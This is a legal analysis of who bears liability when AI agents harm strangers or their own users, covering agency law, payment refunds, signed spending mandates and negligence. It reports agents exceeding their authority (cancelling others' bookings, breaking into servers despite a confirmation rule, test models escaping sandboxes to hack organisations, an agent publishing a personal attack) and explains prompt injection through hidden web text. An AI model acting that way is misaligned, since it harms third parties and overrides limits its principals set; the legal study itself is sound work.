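Several scholars propose extending vicarious liability to AI agents, which would help such strangers. Suppose a travel company's clerk carelessly cancels a stranger's hotel booking. The company is liable if the clerk's carelessness was a legal wrong, even if its managers did nothing wrong. If an AI agent doing the clerk's job makes the same mistake, the stranger has to prove that the company itself was careless, although the harm is the same. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, argue that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one. Vicarious liability would also put the cost of the harm on the party that profits from the agent and assigns its work.

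Vicarious liability is hard to apply to AI agents, partly because it passes on a wrong that somebody else has committed, and software cannot commit a legal wrong. A court would have to ask whether the act would have been wrongful if a human had done it. That is easy enough to answer for a cancelled booking, but harder for tasks that no human does in the same way. Cheong and colleagues point out that AI agents have no equivalent of the professional standards by which courts judge a surgeon or a broker. Benchmarks rank models against one another but don't set a standard for acceptable conduct.

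Scope of employment is another problem. To decide whether an employee acted within it, courts ask whether the conduct was foreseeable and whether it served the employer or the employee. Cheong and colleagues argue that these tests do not carry over to AI agents, which don't get drunk or tired and have no private lives. However, this difference may widen the deployer's liability. If acting outside the scope of employment requires personal motives, an AI agent could hardly ever do so, and the deployer would be liable for almost anything it did.

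Courts could limit that liability by asking whether the harm was a typical risk of the work. An American appeals court used a similar test in *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968). It held the government liable after a drunken sailor returning to a government ship opened the valves of the dry dock where it lay, because sailors coming back drunk is a familiar risk of running ships. By the same reasoning, a company whose agent manages bookings would be liable if the agent wrongly cancelled some, but perhaps not if it attacked a hospital's computers.

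The usual test for who counts as an employee depends on how much control the employer has over the way the work is done. If courts applied it directly to AI agents, deployers could reduce their liability by supervising the agents less, an objection Kolt takes from the legal scholar Matthew Oliver. California has already barred defendants from raising an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

Agency law also makes principals liable for their own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. Gabison and Xian (2025) apply this rule to AI agents in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*. A company that picks an unsuitable agent could be liable for negligent selection. If that agent then hands work to other agents, they think negligent supervision is the more likely claim. Neither claim requires a court to pretend that software is an employee, but the victim must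 again prove carelessness.

The case for vicarious liability is strongest when a business gives an AI agent a job that an employee used to do. It is much weaker against someone like Andrew, who used an agent at home for a personal errand and does not resemble an employer.

### Was the gym cancellation part of the agent's task?

If a court nevertheless treated Andrew's agent like a human assistant, it would have difficulty finding actual authority. Andrew asked for a place in a class and then asked whether he could move up the waitlist, and a reasonable assistant would not take either request as permission to cancel a stranger's reservation. Apparent authority would not apply, because the stranger never dealt with the agent or believed anything about it. Andrew did not ratify the cancellation either, since he told the agent to undo it. If he had learned how the agent got him a better place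 and kept it anyway, a court might find that he had ratified the cancellation.

Vicarious liability gives the opposite result. The agent cancelled the reservation while trying to get Andrew into the class, much as the bus driver in *Limpus* blocked a rival while trying to win passengers. An assistant who does something forbidden to get the job done is still acting within the scope of the job. On that view, the cancellation was at most a detour, and Andrew would be liable for any wrong it involved. But the stranger would still have to show that cancelling a free place on a waitlist is a tort, since vicarious liability applies only if there was a wrong.

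The result changes again if the agent is more like an independent contractor than an employee. Andrew told the software what he wanted and left the method to it, as people do when they hire a plumber. Yao prefers this comparison and uses it in a wider framework that sorts cases by how the human and the AI system worked together.

In tool use, the person controls each step, as with a calculator, and the ordinary law on defective products applies. In joint planning, one side sets the goal and the other works out how to reach it. Usually the human sets the goal, as in the Davos case. Sometimes the human carries out what the AI system suggests, as when the New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. In autonomous drift, the system pursues an aim that no human gave it. Yao compares drift to a frolic and would release the user, leaving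 the developer liable for a defective design.

Yao proposes that courts distinguish joint planning from drift by examining the log of the step that caused the harm. The log should show whether a human had set a goal, whether smaller steps connected that goal to the harmful step, and whether the agent had permission to take that step. Courts should also ask whether the step was risky enough to need the user's confirmation, for instance because it affected someone else or could not be undone.

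In the gym case, Andrew had set the goal of getting into a class. The agent cancelled a stranger's booking without asking, could not reverse the cancellation, and described it as a test of whether it could move him up the waitlist. Press accounts differ on whether this happened before or after Andrew asked about the waitlist, but the cancellation served his goal either way, so the case is joint planning with an unauthorised method. Under the contractor comparison, Andrew would probably not be liable unless he had approved or controlled the method. Responsibility would shift towards whoever built or set up an agent that could cancel other people's bookings without confirmation.

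Yao also applies the framework to the agent that attacked Shambaugh. Yao classifies the case as joint planning at first, because the deployer set a lawful goal of contributing to software projects and blogging about it. The agent began to drift when it responded to a rejected contribution with a personal attack. The deployer's liability would depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs.

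A serious weakness of the contractor comparison is that victims can sue a careless plumber, who may well be insured, but not an AI agent. If the user is not liable, the victim needs a developer who is. Suing the developer may work against a large company selling a finished product, but it works less well against the volunteers behind an open-source program such as OpenClaw, or when the user chose the settings that made the agent dangerous. Yao partly addresses this by making users share the blame when they knowingly switch off safeguards. The framework is a proposal, and Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it against the outcomes of real cases.

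### Developers as hidden principals

Agency law normally assumes that one principal directs one agent. An AI agent's behavior depends on its user's request, but also on its training and on standing instructions from its developer that the user may never see. In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls developers "shadow principals" because they have a lasting but incomplete influence over an agent that is supposed to act for its user.

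Some evidence suggests that this influence can work against users. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents without telling the user they were sponsored. If a developer's hidden instructions lead an agent to harm a stranger, it seems wrong to treat the user as the only principal.

Lee concludes that courts and legislators should adapt agency law to these hidden principals. Cheong and colleagues would instead use statutes to divide duties among the companies involved, but they keep the idea behind vicarious liability, that the party best placed to manage a risk should pay for it. Kolt similarly suggests dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. He uses agency law to identify problems, not as a set of rules to apply directly. In the discrimination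 case *Mobley v. Workday*, a US judge has already let a claim proceed on the theory that a software company was itself the legal agent of the employers who used its product.

Desai and Riedl doubt that new liability rules are the best answer. They treat agency law as a list of harms to avoid, and expect engineering to prevent many of them. They note that an AI agent can buy something only if the seller's system accepts the order, so sellers can control what agents do through the interfaces they offer. But the gym's interface accepted a cancellation from someone who had no right to make it. Their approach leaves a stranger exposed if any system the agent can reach has weak controls.

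### The Singapore working group

Between March and May 2026, IMDA brought together more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives to discuss who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. Members included employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, who did not speak for their companies. The group looked briefly at agency law, then concentrated on contract and negligence. Members thought that when an agent follows its instructions, the law can treat its act as the act of the person who gave them, but that responsibility is harder to assign when the agent departs from them.

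The group's main example, published three months before the gym story, also involves a popular class. A user called Alice asks her agent to sign her up at midnight, and has told it to ask her before doing anything with serious consequences. The agent needs a document with her details, but the cloud service that stores it is down for maintenance. The agent breaks into the cloud company's servers without asking her, noting in its written reasoning that she is asleep and the class may soon be full. The break-in exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves.

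Those customers have no contract with Alice or the company that supplied her agent, and their negligence claims would face several obstacles. A court might decide that the supplier owed them no duty of care, because such a duty would extend to almost everyone. Every party might have taken sensible precautions. A court might also regard hacking as too remote from the everyday errands the agent was sold to do.

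Members disagreed about how serious this last obstacle is. Generally, a defendant must have been able to foresee the type of harm, but not how it would come about. A company using a trading agent may not expect it to steal from other people's accounts, but can expect it to lose money. Some members went further and argued that everyone now knows AI agents behave unexpectedly, so anyone who uses one accepts that risk. But foreseeability would no longer limit liability if "something unexpected" counted as foreseeable, and the group recognised that courts would still need a defined type of harm.

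The group also split over strict liability. Supporters said it would spare victims a long technical argument about which company was at fault. Opponents worried about unlimited claims, and about treating a company that tested its agent carefully the same as one that didn't.

Most members thought the existing common law could handle many cases, although IMDA expects victims to struggle with the cost and difficulty of proving their claims. The group did not settle who should bear the loss when everyone took reasonable care and the agent still did something harmful that nobody foresaw. The victim bears that loss under negligence law, but whoever put the agent to work could bear it under vicarious liability.

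## What if your own agent spends your money wrongly?

An AI agent can also harm the person it works for, as Sebastian Heyneman's did when it committed him to a sponsorship in Davos. Someone in his position knows whose agent it was and usually has contracts with the seller, the bank and the company that supplied the agent. But that person chose to give the agent access to their money, and all three companies can use that choice against them.

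### Mistakes and planted instructions

Many wrong purchases happen because the user's instructions left something out. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight. The ticket fits every preference the user entered, but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

In other cases, someone tricks the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the agent's AI model will read during a task. The model receives both its user's request and the contents of a web page as text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions come from its user. Suppose an agent is comparing kettles, and one page contains an instruction for shopping assistants to add a $200 warranty, written in white letters on a white background. A human shopper wouldn't see the instruction,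 but the model reads it along with the price and may then request to buy the warranty.

Davis Wright Tremaine warns that criminals could use this technique to trigger purchases or extract confidential information. The firm also expects honest sellers to tailor their pages to agents, which will make it hard to tell advertising from manipulation.

### Getting the money back from the seller

The simplest remedy is to return the goods. In the EU and the UK, consumers can cancel most online purchases within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so it doesn't matter that an agent made the mistake. The right does not cover flights, hotel bookings for particular dates or personalised goods, which people may well ask agents to buy. The United States has no general equivalent. The Federal Trade Commission's three-day cooling-off rule excludes purchases made entirely online, so the buyer depends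 on the shop's own policy, and the agent may have bought something marked "final sale".

A buyer who cannot return the goods has to argue that the contract does not bind them. That argument is unlikely to succeed just because the buyer privately told the agent to spend no more than $300. Thomsons explains that under Australian law, a limit on an agent's authority does not affect outsiders unless someone tells them about it. American law on apparent authority suggests the same result, although Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, says it is not settled when a consumer's shopping agent binds the consumer.

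Section 10 of UETA, the American model law on electronic contracts, looks more promising at first. It lets an individual cancel after making an error while dealing with another party's automated system, if that system gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. For example, a shopper might type 1,000 instead of 100 on a website that takes the order without a confirmation page. On discovering the error, the shopper must promptly tell the shop about it and say that they did not intend the order. They must also take reasonable steps to return the goods, and must not have used or benefited from them. The Maine Legislature's enacted version, *MRS Title 10, §9410. EFFECT OF CHANGE OR ERROR*, confirms that a shop cannot remove this right in its terms.

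The rule protects people from mistakes they make with someone else's software. It fits badly when the buyer's own agent chose the wrong product, because the buyer made no error in dealing with the shop's system. The official comments confirm that the rule covers only errors by individuals, and they leave errors by an electronic agent to other rules.

A buyer could reply that the error was their own vague instruction, but they gave it to their own agent, not the shop's. The argument is stronger if the shop supplied the shopping assistant, because the buyer was then dealing with the shop's software. Even so, a confirmation page normally defeats the claim because it gives the buyer a chance to correct the error. It is unclear whether a page shown only to the buyer's agent does the same.

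Section 10 mostly applies the ordinary law of mistake to errors outside this rule. American courts rarely release one party from a contract because of a mistake that the other party had no reason to notice. For example, a shop has reason to suspect an error if it receives an order for 1,000 kettles from a private address, but not if it receives an order for one expensive chair.

If a prompt injection caused the purchase, the buyer's recourse depends largely on who planted the instruction. If the seller did, the buyer can argue that the seller obtained the contract by fraud and cancel it, provided the seller can still be found. If someone else hid the instruction in a customer review, an honest seller who has already shipped the goods can usually keep the sale.

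### When a bank must refund the payment

If the seller refuses, the user can turn to the bank. In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts, and Regulation Z covers credit cards. Both limit how much a consumer can lose to an unauthorised payment.

For debit cards, the limit depends on how quickly the consumer reports the problem, according to Benton's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (2025). A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss or theft owes at most $50. Reporting later can raise this to $500. If the consumer still hasn't reported the problem 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first unauthorised payment, they can be liable without limit for further payments that an earlier report would have prevented.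 If no card was lost or stolen, a consumer who reports within the 60 days owes nothing. The consumer's carelessness does not raise these limits.

A phone call is enough to make the bank start investigating a debit payment. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, but it can take 45 calendar days if it provisionally returns the money in the meantime, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers*. A credit cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use. The card networks' own rules often reduce the consumer's share to nothing.

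All of this protection depends on the payment being "unauthorised". Under Regulation E, which BankersOnline's *Part 1005* reproduces, someone other than the consumer must have started the payment without actual authority, and the consumer must have received no benefit from it. If the consumer gave someone the card or access codes, that person's payments don't count as unauthorised until the consumer tells the bank to stop accepting them.

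The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator of consumer finance, publishes official comments on both regulations. Under its *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who lets a family member or co-worker use their card is fully liable even if that person spends more than the consumer allowed. Its *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* contains almost the same rule for credit cards.

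Goodwin applies these rules to AI agents and calls the position between user and bank largely settled. The comments were written about people, but Goodwin is right about the likely result. If a court treats the agent as the user's tool, the user loses because the user made the payment. If the court looks instead to the company that runs the agent, the user still loses, because the user gave that company access.

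No decision has yet confirmed either one. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. The Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US banks, sees potential gaps in how the existing statutes apply to payments that agents start.

The user has a better argument if a criminal tricked the agent with planted text, which is called prompt injection. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised if a criminal makes it with login details obtained by deception. A user whose agent was tricked into revealing a card number can therefore argue that the criminal's later purchases were unauthorised. This argument is harder to make if the planted text causes the agent itself to pay, because the criminal never obtains the card number.

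Credit card users have slightly more help here. The comment on credit cards, unlike the one on debit cards, also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud, and whoever planted the text arguably did that.

The user should tell the bank immediately that the agent no longer has permission to pay, whatever caused the first wrong payment. This notice will not undo that payment, but it can make later ones unauthorised.

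### Disputing a credit card purchase that was authorised

Credit card users can also dispute some charges without showing that the payment was unauthorised. CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* covers charges for goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. They must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The issuer then has two billing cycles, up to a maximum of 90 days, to resolve the dispute. Until it does, the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount, and the issuer cannot try to collect it or report it as overdue.

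These rules work well when a shop sends the wrong model. They do not cover complaints about the quality of goods the buyer accepted, and they are hard to apply when the shop sent what the agent ordered.

If the seller will not settle a claim, the cardholder can also raise it with the card issuer, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants*. But the cardholder needs a good claim against the seller to do this.

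When a card issuer grants a dispute, it usually recovers the money from the seller through a chargeback, which reverses the payment under the card network's rules. Goodwin expects some users who simply regret a purchase to dispute it as a failure of acceptance or delivery, and expects sellers to bear the cost in practice. Large sellers may be able to pass that cost to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones mostly cannot. A user may therefore get a refund that the law did not clearly entitle them to, paid for by a seller that did nothing wrong.

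### How EU and UK payment law differs

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive and the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, although the payer may have to bear the first €50 in the EU or £35 in the UK. The payer has up to 13 months to report the payment. A record showing that someone used the card does not by itself prove that the payer consented.

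European law has no express counterpart to the American rule on people who overspend with a card they were given. A user could therefore argue that they consented to payments of up to €300, not to one of €900. The bank would answer that the user consented to whatever the agent approved. It could add that giving an agent their security codes was grossly negligent, which would remove the cap on the user's loss. American law is therefore stricter about sharing account access but more lenient about carelessness.

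If an agent overspends, another European rule might let the payer get a refund of an authorised payment made through the seller, as card payments are. The payer must not have approved an exact amount, and the final sum must be more than they could reasonably have expected. They have eight weeks to claim. The rule fits an open-ended hotel or car-hire bill, but a bank could object that the agent approved the exact price at checkout. Courts have not yet decided whether the agent's approval or the payer's own approval counts.

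Banks in the EU and UK must also apply strong customer authentication to many electronic payments, which means checking at least two independent things, such as a password and the user's phone (Freshfields, 2026). For online payments, the check must also be tied to a particular amount and payee. If the user approves each purchase this way, an agent cannot raise a €300 payment to €900 without a new approval. But having to approve each purchase defeats much of the purpose of an agent that shops while its user sleeps. Pinsent Masons considers strong customer authentication poorly suited to autonomous agents.

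According to The Fine Print (2026), a lawyer's blog, the EU's new payment rules will make companies that provide technical support for payments liable if they fail to support this authentication. They will be liable for direct losses up to the value of the transaction. The rules might cover some agent providers, but only for failed authentication, not for an agent's bad choice of product.

In the UK, a user whose agent sends a bank transfer to a fraudster might also be able to recover the money from a bank. Since October 2024, banks have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into making such transfers, up to £85,000. It is unclear whether this applies when the fraudster tricks the consumer's software rather than the consumer.

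British regulators have begun to address these gaps. In March 2026, the Financial Conduct Authority named agentic payments as a policy question in its payments priorities for the first time (Payment Expert, 2026). In July, HM Treasury asked whether rules on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating, noting that the rules predate AI. The consultation closed on 6 October (A&O Shearman, 2026).

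Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) argues that the hardest cases are payments that are neither clearly authorised nor clearly unauthorised. An agent might pay a genuine invoice twice after misreading an update, or choose a fraudulent seller because of manipulated web content. Ashfords would look at how good the permissions and safeguards were and how each party behaved. That seems fairer than putting every loss on one side, but it would slow refunds because each decision would need a small investigation.

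### What the agent's provider owes its user

If neither the seller nor the bank will pay, the user can bring a claim against the company that supplied the agent. American payment law does not settle this dispute, so the contract and general law govern it. Goodwin says the outcome will depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

The user's case is strongest when the product offered a setting and then didn't apply it. A provider that lets people set a $300 limit will struggle to justify a $900 purchase. The flight with the short connection is a harder case because the user never asked for enough time to change planes, though any sensible traveller would expect it. In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires businesses to provide services with reasonable care and skill, and a court could find that a careful travel agent would have noticed the problem.

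Senator Warner's pending bill would add duties of loyalty and care, but it would not set a rule on who bears the loss. A provider's terms of service may also cap what the provider pays. A person who runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw may have no paid supplier to claim against.

### How a signed spending limit works

Many of these disputes arise because the user's limit exists only in a chat with the agent, which the seller and the bank cannot see. A payment mandate puts the limit into a digitally signed document that other companies' computers can check. Google announced one such system, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a later specification, treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, so it assigns the important checks to ordinary, predictable software.

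If the user is present, they see the final basket and price and sign for them directly. If the user wants the agent to shop alone, the process has more steps:

1. The agent drafts the limits, and a screen that no AI model controls shows them to the user for approval. The signed result is an "open" mandate. It names the agent's cryptographic key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent chooses a product, and the seller sends back a signed record of the basket and price.
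3. The agent signs two "closed" mandates for that exact basket. A Checkout Mandate tells the seller what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate tells the payment companies what it may pay.
4. The seller checks the purchase against the user's limits on what to buy. The company that holds the user's payment details, and where relevant the card network, checks the payment limits. If a check fails, the purchase should stop.
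5. The seller and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The payment limits can include a budget, approved sellers, dates and a maximum number of purchases, according to Eco, a payments company. To protect privacy, each company receives only the limits it needs to check, so the seller may never see the user's budget.

In a dispute, the parties can compare the mandates and receipts to check whether the signatures are valid and the documents refer to the same basket. That should establish what the user approved and what the agent bought, but not who pays, because AP2's specification does not cover the process for resolving disputes or the rules on keeping and retrieving records.

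All four global card networks have launched frameworks for agents, according to the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*. Goodwin writes that Visa requires agent providers to register, verify the user's instruction, enforce limits that match it and keep records of each transaction. The network can fine providers that break these rules, but following them does not prevent a user from suing the provider.

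### A $300 limit and a $900 chair

Suppose Maya, who lives in the United States, tells her agent to buy an office chair for at most $300. It buys one for $900 from an honest shop, which delivers what the agent ordered and refuses to take it back.

If the agent used her debit card, the $900 leaves her account immediately. She calls her bank the next day. Under the CFPB's comment about people who exceed their authority, she bears the whole $900, but no court has tested whether that comment also covers software. If a court decided that it doesn't and that the payment was unauthorised, she would owe nothing, because nobody stole her card and she reported the payment in time. She could not keep the chair, because a payment counts as unauthorised only if she got no benefit from it.

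If she paid by credit card, she again owes the full $900 under the same comment. If the purchase counted as unauthorised, she would owe at most $50, and probably nothing, because the CFPB's comments bar liability when someone without authority orders online using only the card's details. The main advantage of a credit card is that she can refuse delivery and file a billing dispute, which lets her withhold the $900 for up to 90 days while the companies argue. Her claim is weak, because the CFPB's example of a justified refusal involves goods that do not match the contract, and this chair does. But the issuer might refund her anyway and charge the shop.

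Now suppose Maya had signed an AP2 mandate with a $300 limit. The company holding her payment details should compare the limit with the $900 price and refuse to release them, so she loses nothing. If the payment goes through anyway, she can prove the limit and the breach, so she has a good claim against whichever company should have stopped it. The claim might be for less than $900 if she can resell the chair.

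The signed limit also strengthens Maya's case against the bank, but it is unsettled by how much. The CFPB's comments protect her after she has told the bank that the agent is "no longer" authorised, and setting a limit at the start is not quite the same. If only a digital wallet company received the limit, the bank can say that nobody told it. She might also use UETA section 10, which lets a party cancel if it followed an agreed procedure for detecting errors and the other party did not, but would have caught the error by doing so. Maya would have to show that the shop had agreed to check her limit, and that an agent's bad decision counts as an error in the electronic record.

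A mandate helps much less when a bad purchase falls within its limits. If planted text leads the agent to buy a worthless chair for $280, the purchase passes every check, and the seller has a mandate signed by Maya that allowed it. She could have reduced that risk by naming approved sellers. The agent also drafts the limits she signs, so if it writes $3,000 instead of $300 and she approves the screen without reading it, the record will show that she agreed to $3,000.

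## Must the victim prove that someone was careless?

The victim usually must prove that someone was careless. A stranger harmed by an AI agent has no contract to enforce, and courts have not yet made deployers liable for their agents in the way employers are liable for employees. The stranger's main claim is therefore negligence, which requires proof that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it by being careless, and that the breach caused damage of a kind the law compensates.

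Suppose Lena has paid $400 for a hotel room. A traveller asks a travel company's AI agent for a room in the same hotel, which is full. The agent finds a flaw in the hotel's booking system, uses it to cancel Lena's reservation and books the room for the traveller. When Lena arrives, the front desk staff tell her that she cancelled too late for a refund. She may have a contract claim against the hotel. If that fails, she could sue the traveller (the user), the travel company (the deployer) or the company that built the agent (the developer).

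### Who has to take care?

In the United States, people whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm to others generally must take reasonable care. California's Civil Code is broader. It makes everyone responsible for injuries resulting from their lack of "ordinary care or skill", as an analysis by the California Legislature notes. English judges compare a new situation with ones where they have already recognised a duty of care, and extend the law in small steps.

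An agent that runs a building's heating can physically hurt people, so whoever deploys it will normally owe them a duty of care. Lena's case is harder everywhere because her loss is only financial. Her strongest claim is against the travel company, because it gave the agent the power to change bookings and other hotel guests were obviously at risk. The developer is less directly involved, and members of the Singapore working group worried that a supplier's duty could extend to almost everyone. But car makers owe a duty to pedestrians they will never meet, so a large number of possible victims does not rule out a duty when the harm is physical. A court would probably expect least of the traveller, who asked for a room and could not test the agent.

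### What counts as carelessness?

A defendant breaches the duty by failing to do what a reasonable person would have done. Under Judge Learned Hand's test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

Suppose the travel company's agent handles a million bookings a year and wrongly cancels a stranger's reservation once in every 20,000. That makes 50 victims a year, who lose $400 each, or $20,000 in total. If software that blocks such cancellations costs $5,000 a year, the company is careless not to have it. But if the only solution is to pay staff $1 to check each booking, the checks cost $1 million a year and the company can reasonably go without them. Lena and the other 49 victims then bear their own losses. Courts rarely have such exact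 figures, but an agent can harm people at a predictable rate without anyone being negligent.

The relevant precautions depend on who is being sued. A user might be careless by switching off a confirmation step or ignoring a warning. A deployer might be careless by giving an agent more access than its task requires, or by failing to respond to complaints. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that claimants suing a developer would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards.

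Two incidents from July 2026 show what evidence against a developer might look like. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) describes how OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards, in an environment connected to the outside world only through another company's software. The models found a flaw in that software, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face two days later. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that left test environments online, although the models had been told they had no internet access.

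In both cases, a claimant could point to a human decision or mistake, such as reducing the safeguards or leaving the connection open. Carelessness is much harder to prove when a well-tested agent does something strange during an ordinary task. Hugging Face's chief executive said after the attack that the company would not sue for the time being, so a court may never examine OpenAI's precautions in a claim by Hugging Face.

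Judges also have no settled standard for what a reasonable AI company does. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, called the standard "a bit unwritten" in *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, an AFP report carried by eNCA. But a company cannot escape liability just because its competitors are equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a company liable because two of its tugs lacked working radios, which would have picked up a storm warning. The court did so even though few tugs carried radios.

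Lena's lawyers could also use the industry's own promises as evidence. In September 2026, AI executives signed a commitment at the White House that calls for "layers of controls and audits", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump called it "morally binding", but it does not create a legal duty. Still, a company whose executive signed it will find it awkward to argue that such controls are unreasonable.

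Calo expects negligence law to push AI companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. That pressure can work even if few victims sue, as long as companies and their insurers fear the claims. It works less well for small losses like Lena's, because a company can safely ignore a claim that costs more to bring than it is worth.

### Surprising behaviour and several contributors

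Lena must next show that she would still have her room if the defendant had taken care. For example, if the travel company carelessly failed to monitor the agent, it could argue that monitoring would have revealed the cancellation only the next day, after she had lost the room.

She must also show that this type of harm was foreseeable. Even if nobody predicted that the agent would exploit this particular flaw, a travel company can foresee that an agent with access to booking systems might cancel the wrong reservation. Foreseeability is harder to show if the agent did something unrelated to travel, such as publishing an insult. Each publicised incident makes this easier to prove for later claimants. Calo told AFP that OpenAI could point to the lack of precedent, but that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen."

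Several companies may have contributed to the harm, and each can blame the others. The developer might say that the travel company gave the agent too much access, while the travel company might say that the developer sold it an agent that ignores other people's rights. If a court finds both at fault, California law lets Lena collect her whole financial loss from either company, and the two must then settle how to split the cost.

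If two defendants were both careless but only one caused the harm, the victim may be able to rely on *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters had carelessly fired towards a third man, who could not prove whose pellet hit his eye. The Supreme Court of California made each hunter liable unless he could show that the pellet was not his. The victim must still show that every defendant was careless.

Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, rejects the common view that unpredictable AI requires a new law of causation. He compares these cases with medical malpractice, where it may be uncertain whether a treatment would have changed the patient's recovery. Some courts have responded by compensating for the lost chance. In *Herskovits v. Group Health* (1983), the Supreme Court of Washington allowed a claim over a late cancer diagnosis that had allegedly reduced a man's chance of survival from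 39% to 25%, even though he would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis.

That reasoning would suit someone removed from a waitlist, who lost only a chance of getting a place. But many American courts apply it only to medical cases, and England's highest court refused to apply it even to a late cancer diagnosis in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). Herbosch is right that courts have solved similar problems before, but a victim may live somewhere whose courts have not adopted the solution.

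### Why losing only money can defeat the claim

Lena can prove her $400 loss with two receipts, but she still may not be able to recover it. Negligence law normally excludes pure economic loss, and she has suffered no injury or property damage.

In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors carelessly cut the electricity cable to a factory, which spoiled the metal in its furnace. The factory recovered the value of that metal and the profit it would have made on it. It could not recover the profit on four more batches that it was unable to make during the power cut, because that loss did not result from the damage to the metal. Judges worry that without this limit, one small mistake could make a defendant liable to an unlimited number of people.

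There are exceptions. Jake Moffatt recovered a purely financial loss from Air Canada because he had reasonably relied on what its chatbot told him. Lena did not rely on anything, so she would probably lose in England.

California is somewhat more generous. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), its Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a builder for business it lost because of his slow work on the premises, even though the two had no contract. But in 2019 the same court rejected claims by businesses that had lost customers because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. Lena's case falls between these two. She had no connection with the travel company before the cancellation, but the agent took one identifiable person's room, so a ruling in her favour would not allow unlimited claims.

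French law has no general bar on claims for pure economic loss, so a claim over the same cancelled booking could be good in Paris and hopeless in London.

### Can a court infer carelessness from what happened?

Anat Lior's example of a self-driving car that runs a red light relies on an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". In *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who could not prove what had gone wrong inside. Barrels do not normally fall out of windows unless somebody is careless, so the warehouse owner had to explain the accident.

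The rule traditionally requires an event that does not normally happen without carelessness, caused by something under the defendant's control. A cancelled booking may fail the first requirement, because if even careful companies' agents make such mistakes at a known rate, one mistake is weak evidence of carelessness. The red-light example is easier because society already has a clear rule for drivers.

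The second requirement is hard to meet when several companies share control of the agent. The Supreme Court of California relaxed it in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), where a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. He had been unconscious and could not say which doctor or nurse had hurt him, so the court required all of them to explain their conduct. Lena is in a similar position because she knows nothing about how the agent works. But the medical staff had all taken responsibility for the patient's care, and neither the travel company nor the developer had taken on a similar responsibility for Lena.

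The European Commission proposed similar help for victims in 2022. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, so victims who sue for carelessness depend on each EU country's rules of proof.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since 1 January 2026, Californian law has prevented defendants from blaming the AI system itself. Section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, added by Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the claimant. Such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*).

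The section's definition of AI includes AI agents, because it covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs that can influence its surroundings. The word "used" also covers people like Andrew, who run an agent at home. The bill's sponsor, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, had a different kind of harm in mind. In her office's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), she mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

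The law bars defendants from arguing that the agent's independent decision breaks the link between them and the harm. In Lena's case, the travel company could not escape liability by saying that the agent cancelled her booking on its own. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as narrow but targeted.

Lena must still prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The legislature's September 2025 amendments clarified that a defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The travel company could therefore argue that no reasonable business would have expected the agent to exploit the flaw, or that the developer was to blame.

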